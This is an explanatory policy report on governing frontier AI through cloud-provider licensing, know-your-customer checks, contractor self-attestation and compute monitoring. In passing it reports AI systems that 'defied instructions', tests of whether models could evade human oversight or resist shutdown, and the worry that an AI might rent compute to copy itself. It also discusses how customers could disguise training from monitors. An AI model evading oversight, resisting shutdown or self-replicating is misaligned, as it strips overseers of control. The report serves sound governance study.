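# Licensing Cloud Providers and Requiring Federal Contractors to Self-Attest as Tools of AI Governance

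## What are the two proposals, and who made them?

In May 2023, Microsoft made two proposals for governing advanced AI in the United States, both of which would work through companies that the federal government can already reach. The first would allow only data centers with a government licence to train or run the most capable AI models. The second would require companies selling certain AI systems to federal agencies to sign a statement that they follow a set of risk management practices. Microsoft took both proposals to the Senate that September. In December 2026 it returned to Congress with a longer and in some ways tougher list of requests, in which the two original ideas are harder to find.

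Both proposals aim to influence AI development through something developers can't easily do without, because supervising every developer is hard when some are small and some are abroad. The most capable models need a great deal of specialised hardware, and few companies own enough of it. The US government is also a large customer, and it can refuse to buy from firms that don't meet its terms.

### The basic terms

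*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. In training, a developer uses huge amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Training requires thousands of accelerators in one place. These are chips built for the calculations that AI models need, and Nvidia's data center GPUs are the best known. The Iowa machine on which OpenAI developed its GPT models had more than 10,000 advanced GPUs and 285,000 ordinary processor cores, according to Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), the policy paper that contains both proposals. Microsoft built the machine for OpenAI's exclusive use and announced it in 2020. Running a finished model for the public also takes a lot of compute, though on less specialised machines.

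A *cloud provider* is a company that rents out computers in its data centers. Some customers rent computing power and install their own software on it, which is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Others pay for access to a finished model that the provider runs for them, as Microsoft's customers did with GPT-4.

A *licence* is permission that the government grants before an activity starts. It carries conditions, and the government can withdraw it. Here, a cloud licence is the permission a provider would need before hosting specified kinds of AI work.

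*Know-your-customer* (KYC) checks come from banking. A bank has to verify who its customers are, judge how risky each one is, and watch transactions for signs of money laundering or other crime. A cloud provider under a similar duty would have to find out who is renting its machines and watch for suspicious use. KYC checks and licences often appear together in AI policy, but a government can order providers to check their customers without requiring anyone to get permission to operate. This distinction matters for what Microsoft asked for in 2026.

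*Self-attestation* is a company's signed statement that it meets a requirement, made without an outside check beforehand. The main alternative is third-party assessment, where an independent assessor checks the same requirement. Self-attestation is quicker and cheaper, but the buyer relies on the company's word.

### The 2023 blueprint

Microsoft published the blueprint on 25 May 2023, with a foreword by Brad Smith, its vice chair and president. The week before, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked Congress to create a licensing regime for the most capable models. Microsoft, which ran OpenAI's models in its data centers, endorsed both that request and a new regulator to oversee the regime. It also argued that to enforce a licence for models, the government would have to license the data centers where developers build and run them. Such models need huge amounts of computing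 power, which makes the data centers "an effective control point".

In its blueprint, Microsoft treated AI as a stack of technologies, with different companies in charge of different parts, and proposed separate duties at three layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Duties that Microsoft proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Programs that put a model's output to use, such as ChatGPT | Comply with existing laws, and with new ones as they arrive |
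| Models | Powerful pre-trained models such as GPT-4, and the interfaces through which applications reach them | Meet safety and security requirements before release; then get a licence to deploy for permitted uses, in a licensed data center, with monitoring afterwards |
| Infrastructure | Data centers, their chips, and the software that speeds up training | Hold a licence that depends on security, export control compliance, and safety protocols for AI that manages critical infrastructure |

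Microsoft saw little need for new law at the top layer. A bank, for example, may not discriminate by race in mortgage decisions, whether staff or software makes them, and the same regulators can enforce that rule in both cases. Microsoft proposed licences only at the two lower layers, and only for what it described as a small number of very advanced models.

The blueprint only partly settles which models those are. Microsoft suggested starting with a threshold based on training compute, because officials can measure it. But it called this proxy imperfect and unlikely to last, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. It wanted to move soon to a threshold based on what a model can do, and conceded that nobody had yet worked out how to define one. This seems right, and it is a weakness for a scheme that relies on data centers, because a provider can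 count the chips a customer rents far more easily than it can judge the capabilities of the model the customer is training.

The licence for data centers would apply at two points, and the reasons for it differ.

One is the training and running of highly capable models. (Microsoft's wording wavers a little. One passage covers data centers used for "testing or deployment", while the chart of duties has training and deployment.) To qualify, an operator would have to show technical capability in cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly compliance with export controls, the rules on which technology may go abroad. Further duties would follow once it held the licence:

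- protect the models from attack, and exchange threat intelligence with the developer and the regulator;
- check the identity of the customers using a model, at least for sensitive uses;
- possibly report to the regulator any use of compute large enough to look like a major training run;
- help the government enforce export controls.

The developer would need its own licence, with conditions such as advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, and testing by internal and outside experts before release. The data center would serve partly as a check on that licence, since an operator that knows its customers can help the regulator confirm that a developer has the permissions it needs.

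The other point is AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, a water system or city traffic. Microsoft wanted these systems to have "safety brakes", ways for people to disengage or shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Developers would build the brakes in, and operators would test them regularly. The licensed data center would give people a second, separate place to intervene if the application's controls failed. The criteria for this category are that the system affects large networks, handles physical inputs and outputs, acts at least semi-autonomously, and could cause large-scale harm. None depends on training compute, so in principle a fairly modest model running a power grid could fall under the rule.

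The licence would not be reserved for the big cloud companies in either case. Microsoft wrote that a utility or a model developer could build its own computing facilities and qualify. Smaller firms might not be able to afford to qualify, and Microsoft has an obvious commercial interest in whether they can.

The blueprint also addresses the objection that AI systems could work around the brakes if they become more capable than people. Microsoft responded by citing tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude by the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, which concluded that neither was capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. The tests were decent evidence about the models of early 2023, but not about whether a brake would hold against a much stronger system. Microsoft acknowledged this limitation by calling for continued research and testing.

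### Know your cloud, customer and content

Microsoft grouped these duties under the label KY3C, which it adapted from banking's "know your customer" principle. The customer part would require whichever company deals directly with a user (the model developer, the application provider or the cloud operator) to know who that user is, at least where the use is sensitive. Microsoft left open which of these companies should collect and keep the data.

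Conversely, "know your cloud" would require the developer of a powerful model to check its cloud provider, and to build and deploy the model only in licensed data centers. The licence would therefore bind developers as well as providers. With several licensed providers on the market, developers could still choose between them.

"Know your content" would require labels on AI-generated material, such as video or audio, so that the public can identify it. It has little to do with data centers.

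### The attestation proposal

The second proposal takes up much less of the blueprint. In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had released its AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), voluntary guidance on how organizations can identify and manage the risks of AI. Microsoft promised to implement the framework itself and asked the president for an executive order requiring companies that sell "critical AI systems" to the government to self-attest that they were implementing it too.

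The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, would issue guidance to agencies buying AI services for "critical decision systems". These agencies could buy only from suppliers that had attested to meeting minimum requirements set by a new program office for the framework. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, would work with OMB to draft optional standard contract language and would help train purchasing staff. Microsoft's list of steps includes no outside check on suppliers' attestations.

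Microsoft defines a critical decision system as one that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. Attestation and the licence mostly address different risks, so attestation is not a lighter version of the licence. If an agency bought a simple program that ranks applicants for housing aid, the vendor would have to attest, even if the program ran on an ordinary office computer. A developer that trains a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability so far) and never sells to the government would need a licensed data center but would not have to attest to anything. The two proposals overlap only where a highly capable model goes into a system that the government buys for consequential decisions.

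### The Senate testimony

On 12 September 2023, Smith testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee whose leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, had proposed a framework for AI legislation. Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, supported the framework as "a strong and positive step". By Smith's account, the senators wanted a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, a risk-based approach to AI models and uses, and requirements for transparency and security.

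As Smith described it, the senators' licence covers models and uses. Microsoft's own suggestions add a licence for data centers. Developers of highly capable models "would have to use licensed AI cloud infrastructure", and the provider would have to keep proving to a regulator that it had protected its facilities against attack. Smith also repeated the request that AI controlling critical systems run on licensed infrastructure, with a slightly narrower scope than in May. Regulators could focus at first on highly capable systems, which would probably exclude a less capable model running a power grid.

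The self-attestation proposal changed more between May and September. In May, the president was to order it. In September, Smith asked Congress to require it of federal contractors "as a condition of bidding on federal contracts", following existing cybersecurity rules for contractors. The requirement would begin with critical decision systems and could expand as more of the industry adopted the practices. A statute would be harder to get than an executive order, but also harder for a later president to undo.

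### What Microsoft asked for in December 2026

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft published a blog post by Smith and a long white paper, and asked Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. The company no longer offered the reassurance it had drawn from the 2023 tests. Smith (2026), in *AI safety can't wait*, wrote that AI systems had "defied instructions" that year and that AI-enabled cyberattacks had taken down services. The white paper, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), refers to loss-of-control incidents in the previous six months.

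*Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists the five steps in the request: legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, safety regulation with government evaluations for frontier models, measures against misuse that include customer checks by cloud providers, preparation for AI incidents, and international collaboration.

The customer checks are the clearest link to the 2023 blueprint, and they have expanded since then. The blueprint made checking customers "in certain instances" one duty of a licensed cloud operator. Microsoft now wants checks at several points in the supply of AI. Providers would identify who is obtaining frontier-scale compute or elevated access to high-risk capabilities, find out who ultimately controls that access, and watch for signs of evasion or serious misuse. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't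 Wait*, a summary for IT staff, the checks would also cover intermediaries and continue after a customer gains access. Part of the motive is competition with China. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that US lawmakers worry that Chinese companies barred from buying advanced chips can still rent them from American cloud providers.

The power to halt a release is more of a departure. Microsoft wants the government to have "explicit legal authority", as quoted from the post by KBY Technologies, to stop or postpone the release of a model that officials consider too dangerous. A licensing regime requires the government's agreement before a developer can deploy, whereas a halt power lets the developer go ahead unless officials notice the danger and act in time. Microsoft would narrow that gap by making government testing compulsory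 before release for models at the "true frontier". For those few models, testing combined with a power to halt comes fairly close to a licence, though it does not license the data center.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would get lighter treatment, but accounts differ on how much. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* that Microsoft wants them exempted from government testing. KBY Technologies describes an exemption only for open-weight models below the frontier. According to The News International, Smith presented customer checks as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models, presumably because people still need to rent compute to run the larger ones.

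Some of the 2026 ideas go well beyond the blueprint. Smith would bar private companies from AI built to break encryption, and from letting AI systems improve themselves with unlimited compute and no meaningful human oversight. He also asked lawmakers to consider capping the compute that companies may use at the absolute frontier. In a CNBC interview that Constantin quoted, Smith said that by 2029 or 2030 "maybe that compute should be in a national lab". Sataua (2026), in *Microsoft’s president compares AI’s most dangerous capabilities to nuclear power*, reported Smith's analogy that private companies can generate nuclear electricity but may not possess the fuel that powers nuclear submarines.

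Neither of the two original proposals, a licence for data centers and self-attestation by contractors, appears in the white paper's table of contents or among the measures in its executive summary. Microsoft has not disowned them there, and it describes the new framework as building on the priorities of the 2023 blueprint. The framework keeps safety brakes but now puts them under external control. Microsoft also asks for a combination of companies' internal evaluations, independent assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing for the gravest risks, with more outside scrutiny as the risk rises. These checks apply to models, whereas the 2023 attestation covered a vendor's management practices, so they do not simply replace it. Still, Microsoft thought self-attestation was a good place to start in 2023, and by 2026 it was putting much more weight on outside checks.

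The new requests also face political obstacles. The Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto a bipartisan bill, according to press reports that KBY Technologies summarises. The administration has its own framework, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. The framework was still unpublished in October 2026, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. As of December 2026, neither of Microsoft's two 2023 proposals is law.

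## What would a cloud licence require, and what can a provider see?

Microsoft's blueprint listed the main conditions of a data center licence and left most of the detail to a future regulator. Two later papers fill in some of that detail. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a system of customer checks for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines the wider set of jobs that providers could do for a regulator, and which of them are technically possible. Both papers are more about providers' duties than about licensing, but a licence would consist largely of those duties.

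### Getting the licence

Large cloud providers, such as Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, would need a licence. But a rule that covered only companies renting out computers would miss developers that train models in their own data centers. Heim and colleagues therefore count in-house computing as compute provision, so that a company can't escape the rules by labelling its usage as internal. They exclude services that only offer access to finished models, though under Microsoft's proposal the data center behind such a service would still need a licence.

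The regulator would also have to set a minimum size, because otherwise every firm with a rack of accelerators would have to apply. It could base the minimum on the speed of a cluster, a group of linked computers that can work on the same job. Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required companies to report any cluster with fast internal networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take roughly 100,000 accelerators running at 10^15 operations per second each.

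Another choice is whether to license buildings or companies. Microsoft refers to licensed data centers, while Heim and colleagues focus on the legal entity that owns and operates them. Licensing a building gives inspectors a definite set of machines to look at, but licensing a company makes it easier to deal with a provider that spreads one customer's work over several sites.

An applicant would have to show that it can protect what it hosts. Providers already guard their premises, keep the hardware's built-in software up to date, isolate customers from one another and run firewalls. Customers look after their own data, staff and user accounts. Heim and colleagues judged that if both sides follow good practice, these measures would probably stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hacking groups. Because frontier models are valuable targets for theft, a licence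 that only certified current practice would add little. Heim and colleagues suggest tougher standards for any provider able to train frontier models, and point to FedRAMP, the US program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, which sets stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. Even a very strict licence for the provider wouldn't be enough by itself, because a model's weights could still be stolen through a developer's carelessness.

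"Safety architecture" is harder to define as a licence condition. Microsoft's plan for safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure implies, at a minimum, that the operator could cut off a running system.

The effect of requiring export compliance depends on the export rules. The US controls of 2023 did not cover renting chips through the cloud, so a provider could comply fully and still serve the Chinese customers that the controls were meant to exclude. To fix this, Egan and Heim proposed requiring providers to get special permission before supplying very large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organizations subject to trade restrictions. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because it would reduce American providers' market share and push China towards its own hardware. A ban would also give up the provider's ability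 to cut off a customer's compute at any time, which is impossible once chips have been exported.

### Checking customers

Once a provider has its licence, its main continuing duty would be to know its customers. Egan and Heim would apply the checks only above a threshold of total compute, initially the amount used to train models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In 2023 this would have covered a handful of models. Developers at that level could afford the paperwork, since GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, lowering it as better algorithms achieved more with the same compute, or raising it if society became better at handling the risks. Customers often buy more compute during a project, so a provider would have to keep a running total for each customer and start the checks before the customer reached the threshold.

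For a customer near the threshold, the provider would:

- collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and board members;
- identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25% of the company;
- verify these details against government registries;
- ask what the compute is for, and whether the customer is subletting it;
- watch for changes, such as apparent training by a customer who had said it would only run finished models;
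- report customers who match a "high-risk" profile, and keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

The government would define the high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggest basing it on sanctions lists, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and requests for far more compute than today's leading models need. The last criterion would also apply to a respectable American laboratory. They also want providers to verify that each customer is a legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent machines to copy itself, a concern that looked more remote in 2023 than it does now.

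The scheme copies one that American banks have worked under for decades, with mixed results. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. The checks are also expensive. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. A cloud version should cost far less if the threshold stays high, because few of a provider's customers come near it.

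A regulator could make this scheme a condition of a licence, and could also use providers to enforce other rules. For example, if Congress required developers to follow certain safety practices, a provider could ask them to confirm that they do before giving them access to its machines. The scheme covers only training, and Egan and Heim left the running of finished models for later policy. Microsoft's licence would cover both.

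### Reporting, intervening and withdrawal

Heim and colleagues sort a provider's possible duties into four roles.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility, as Heim and colleagues judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and machines from theft and attack | Feasible against low-end threats |
| Record keeper | Keeps information on who uses how much compute | Highly feasible; providers already do much of it |
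| Verifier | Checks a customer's identity, the type of job and its size | Likely feasible for very large jobs; details of code or data remain out of reach unless the provider reads them |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access to compute | Highly feasible for a whole account; not yet possible for a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data |

Record keeping is fairly passive, since the provider could hold its records privately until an authority with legal power asked for them, for instance to trace who had trained a model that later caused harm. Verification takes active work because the provider has to compare what a developer declares with the pattern of use on its machines. If a developer declared that it was training several small models, which the rules allow without notice, the provider would flag any mismatch with that pattern.

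A regulator might also want providers to report very large training runs automatically. A stronger rule would require providers to withhold compute until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval.

If something goes wrong, the provider can slow a job down, stop it, or close the customer's account. Acting against a single model is much harder. If a developer runs ten models on one account and the regulator objects to one of them, the provider has to rely on the developer to identify that model's jobs, look inside the jobs itself, or shut down all ten models.

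Withdrawing the provider's own licence would stop every customer's licensed work there at once, including the work of developers who had broken no rule, and few other companies could take it on at short notice. The problem is worse for AI that controls critical infrastructure, because a city could lose the system that runs its power grid because a data center failed an audit. A workable regime would probably need milder penalties, such as fines or a ban on new frontier customers, and a period in which existing customers could move. If withdrawal were the only penalty, providers might not believe the regulator would use it, because it would do so much damage.

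### What the records show

Providers learn a good deal without reading customer data. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. Billing records list the hardware type, number of machines and hours of use, which customers can hardly falsify because the provider owns the machines. Names, payment details and internet addresses are easier to fake. For maintenance, providers also log power consumption and traffic between machines, and some log how busy each accelerator and its memory are.

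These records give a provider some indication of what kind of job is running. As of 2024, a frontier training run would occupy tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network. It would keep them busy at a fairly constant rate, produce regular patterns of traffic between machines, and exchange little data with the internet, whereas a model that serves the public constantly exchanges data with its users.

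A provider can also use the records to estimate the job's size, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simple method multiplies the hardware's speed by the time the customer had it and by the share of its capacity the customer is assumed to have used. The more precise method measures the chips' activity directly, for example with built-in counters. Both methods give an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have used some of the operations for other work.

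A provider can't see a model's training data or design, or whether the developer tested it for safety. It can ask what the compute is for, but Egan and Heim concede that the answer is hard to verify, partly because some providers sell services that technically prevent the provider from looking at customers' data. Even full access to the code wouldn't reveal whether a model will be dangerous. Developers find that out mainly by testing the trained model, so a licence for data centers can't replace tests by developers or officials.

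Providers may become able to verify some of the details without seeing a customer's code or data. Many modern chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that can keep code and data confidential while proving selected facts about them. A developer might use it to prove that it ran a particular safety test without handing over the model. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this method for everyday use in data centers.

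### How long it takes to reach 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and uses them for one training run. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose the run achieves 40% of peak speed, a percentage called the utilization.

Effective speed: 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

Time to reach 10^26 FLOP: 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

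The provider knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the number of days, but it has to measure or guess the utilization. The run would take 193 days at 30% utilization, 116 days at 50%, and 58 days even at an impossible 100%. So a provider with only billing records could clear any customer who had held this cluster for less than 58 days, but would have to look more closely at the others.

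A provider can't tell from the invoice whether the 145 days went into training one model. Ten runs of 10^25 FLOP each would produce the same invoice, and so would five months of serving a finished model to the public. A customer who switched providers halfway through would use only 5 × 10^25 FLOP at each, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total.

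The example also shows a weakness in licensing by cluster size. These 20,000 chips have a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, a fifth of the level at which the 2023 executive order required companies to report a cluster. A licence with the same cut-off would not cover this facility, even though it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in under five months.

### Telling training from other work

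Because a customer's bill alone can't separate one large run from other uses, providers would need a way to classify jobs. In early work, classifiers built on a public set of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs from MIT identified which of ten designs an AI job used with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to commercial data centers. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

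Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, got better results on whether a chip is training a model, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know. Their classifier used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already supply, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. None of these readings exposes a customer's code, data or model weights. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, the classifier was 98.2% accurate. Training should be detectable this way because, after running data forward through the model, a chip works backward to calculate corrections. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and the energy it uses is difficult to hide.

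The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. A provider that ran it on a thousand such jobs would get around 30 false alarms, so it would make sense to classify only the largest jobs. Accuracy also falls when a customer disguises training as something else. The biggest tests used eight accelerators at a time, so they are good evidence that training looks different from other work on a single machine, but much weaker evidence about a run spread over 20,000 chips. Runs of that size might well be easier to spot, because they also leave a pattern in the network traffic.

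All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. A provider monitoring a tenant can trust its own instruments, but a regulator monitoring a developer's private data center gets its readings from the developer's software, which could invent them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on that software by clamping a current sensor to the power supply of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Using power draw alone, their classifier distinguished training, the running of finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. The most recognizable sign of training was the update to the model's weights at the end of each step. Disguising the work lowered the detection rate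 here too, though training the classifier on disguised examples recovered much of the loss.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip. A regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site, which is plausible for a few licensed facilities but much less so for hundreds. A real inspector would also watch for hours, not five seconds. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) comes closer to this, with 23.4 hours of recordings from 62 runs, some of which mix training and running a finished model on the same chip. But all its AI jobs use one design with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

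There is also a more basic problem that better sensors won't solve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and running a model may stop being a reliable boundary for regulators. Developers increasingly get better results by using more compute when a model runs, and fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further with relatively little compute, is also becoming more powerful. A provider might therefore classify every job correctly and still miss where a model's capability came from.

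### Does training compute pick out the right models?

The 2023 executive order set 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for reporting a training run. In 2024, Heim and colleagues described this threshold as sparing existing systems while capturing the next generation. Much of that next generation now falls below it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource.

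The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread that cites a clarification on Twitter. The same post calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied in the thread that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That seems right, so a 10^26 threshold might still catch the company's most capable systems. But it would miss models that were at the frontier when Anthropic released them, which a frontier licence is meant to cover.

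The threshold would also treat competitors unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate of any model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to data from the research group Epoch AI published by Our World in Data. The seven highest estimates all belong to models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in that database have no estimate, including many of the newest, and Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. The lack of reliable public estimates strengthens the case for having providers keep records, with or without the threshold. Outsiders have to guess the size of a training run, but the provider that hosted it can calculate an upper limit from its billing records.

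One response is to lower the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A threshold of 10^26 in 2023 would then have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 by 2026. The cluster in the example would reach that in 18 days, and a customer with only 2,500 accelerators would reach it in 145. Each reduction brings in smaller companies and weakens the argument that the rules affect only a few firms that can easily afford them.

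Another response is to trigger the rules by capability, as Microsoft wanted to do eventually. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would commit not to cross a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone would miss the gains that models make there. Loss is also hard to use for a cloud licence, because a provider has to decide before training starts whether to check a customer. At that point the provider knows how much compute the customer has ordered but has no model to measure. During training, it sees the loss only if the developer reports it.

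A third option is to look at the company's total compute rather than the size of individual runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to think the total matters. He uses a model in which the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI and compute is the amount available for experiments. Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. METR, an independent evaluator, had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli calculates that this share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute the company would have had reason to buy, and concludes that this favours limits on research compute. Such a limit would cover thousands of small experiments that are each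 too small to reach a single-run threshold.

A company-wide trigger would easily identify the largest developers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Providers already total each customer's usage for billing, so they could report what the trigger needs. The regulator would have to add up the totals from several providers and from each developer's own data centers. To count only research compute, it would also have to subtract the compute that serves paying users, which again requires someone to classify the jobs.

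Company size is still a crude guide to danger. A rule based on it would miss a small team that uses modest compute to build a specialised model, such as one that helps to design toxic chemicals, and Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss such models too. For general-purpose models, the most promising design is probably to use total compute to determine whose work a provider must check, and tests of the model to determine which further duties apply. The regulator could then set the compute threshold fairly low, because crossing it would trigger only an identity check and some record keeping, while heavier obligations would depend on evidence about the model itself.

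## What have governments already tried with cloud providers?

In January 2024 the US government proposed a rule that would make cloud providers check only their foreign customers, but it has not finalized the rule. In November 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to introduce a licence that affects some data centers abroad, to keep computing power away from companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. No federal law yet requires a data center to get a licence before it trains or runs a frontier model for an American company.

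### The customer-identification rule

The rule began as a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them, and moved to new ones before investigators could get their records. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

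The department asked for public comments that September but had not proposed a rule by October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Under that order, providers would also have to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers too. Commerce combined the instructions from both orders in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls.

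Under the proposal, US providers of IaaS would have to:

- run a written customer identification program, and collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and internet addresses;
- work out which customers are foreign or have a foreign beneficial owner, and verify who those people are;
- keep the records for two years after the customer closes or last uses the account;
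- end their relationship with any foreign reseller that fails to run such a program, within 30 days of receiving evidence of the failure;
- report foreign customers' training runs for models that meet technical conditions set by the department;
- certify every year that they have updated the program and that it complies.

Commerce could also impose "special measures". If it found a pattern of cyberattacks, it could ban or restrict accounts held by a particular foreign person or by customers in a whole country.

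Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the Commerce proposal has no minimum size for the identity checks. It even covers free trials, because a hacker needs very little computing power. But it has a large gap for AI governance, because the rule would no longer apply to an account once the provider had established that the customer and its owners were American. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore train any model on rented machines without triggering a report.

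The duty to report training runs depends on what the provider knows, and the bureau defined knowledge broadly. It includes being aware that a run is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a provider deliberately avoids the facts. A provider couldn't escape the duty by refusing to look at its billing records. The provider would report who the customer was and that the run existed, but nothing about the model's safety.

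The annual certification is a form of self-attestation by cloud providers, so it combines elements of Microsoft's two ideas. The bureau could inspect a provider's written program and assess its compliance, but it only asked for comments on whether to require audits. A provider could be penalized for a false or missing certification. The law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR) noted that violations could bring civil penalties, criminal fines and up to 20 years in prison.

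### Cost, objections and present status

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because officials didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on about 25 providers, and the high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the bureau thought most of them would probably not be affected.

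Even the high figure may understate the cost for the biggest providers. It assumes that each company opens 1,000 covered accounts a year and spends about 20 minutes, or $39, checking each one, for a total of $38,940. At that rate, a provider that opened 100,000 such accounts would spend $3.9 million a year, which is still small for a company the size of Amazon or Microsoft. The burden would be heavier for a small hosting company with many cheap accounts, which is a good argument for the compute threshold that Egan and Heim wanted. The bureau did not put a dollar value on the benefits because it lacked the data.

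In the 21 comments on the 2021 notice, commenters generally supported checking customers' identities, and many wanted broad record keeping. Most also worried about the cost, and some asked to be allowed to focus on risky customers, which the bureau largely granted. Two objections are harder to answer. One is that skilled hackers will get past identity checks anyway, and the other is that special measures would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States.

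The first objection seems stronger for hacking than for AI training. A hacker can rent a small server with a stolen credit card and abandon it the next day, while a large training run lasts for months and costs millions of dollars, so the provider has more time and more reason to find out who is paying. The bureau put both activities under one rule, but the complaints about the cost of checking small customers apply mostly to the hacking part.

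WSGR criticised the definitions in the 2024 proposal. The definition of IaaS seems to be limited to services on which customers run their own software, but the bureau also wanted it to cover services with a fixed function, such as proxy servers and domain name resolution. That could subject many smaller companies to the rules. WSGR also warned that the definition of a reportable model was so loose that providers could have to report nearly every foreign customer training an AI model. The bureau could have fixed this by publishing a clear technical threshold, which it had promised to do separately.

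Comments closed in April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in a database of federal rules, lists no final rule for the proposal. That is weak evidence by itself, but it fits with Microsoft's request in December 2026, which The News International described as Smith renewing a call for the government to mandate customer screening. He would have little reason to ask for a mandate if providers already had to screen customers.

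### The legal basis

Both executive orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Under this 1977 law, the president can declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and then regulate many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. President Obama declared such an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) presented Biden's AI order to Congress as a further step under that emergency.

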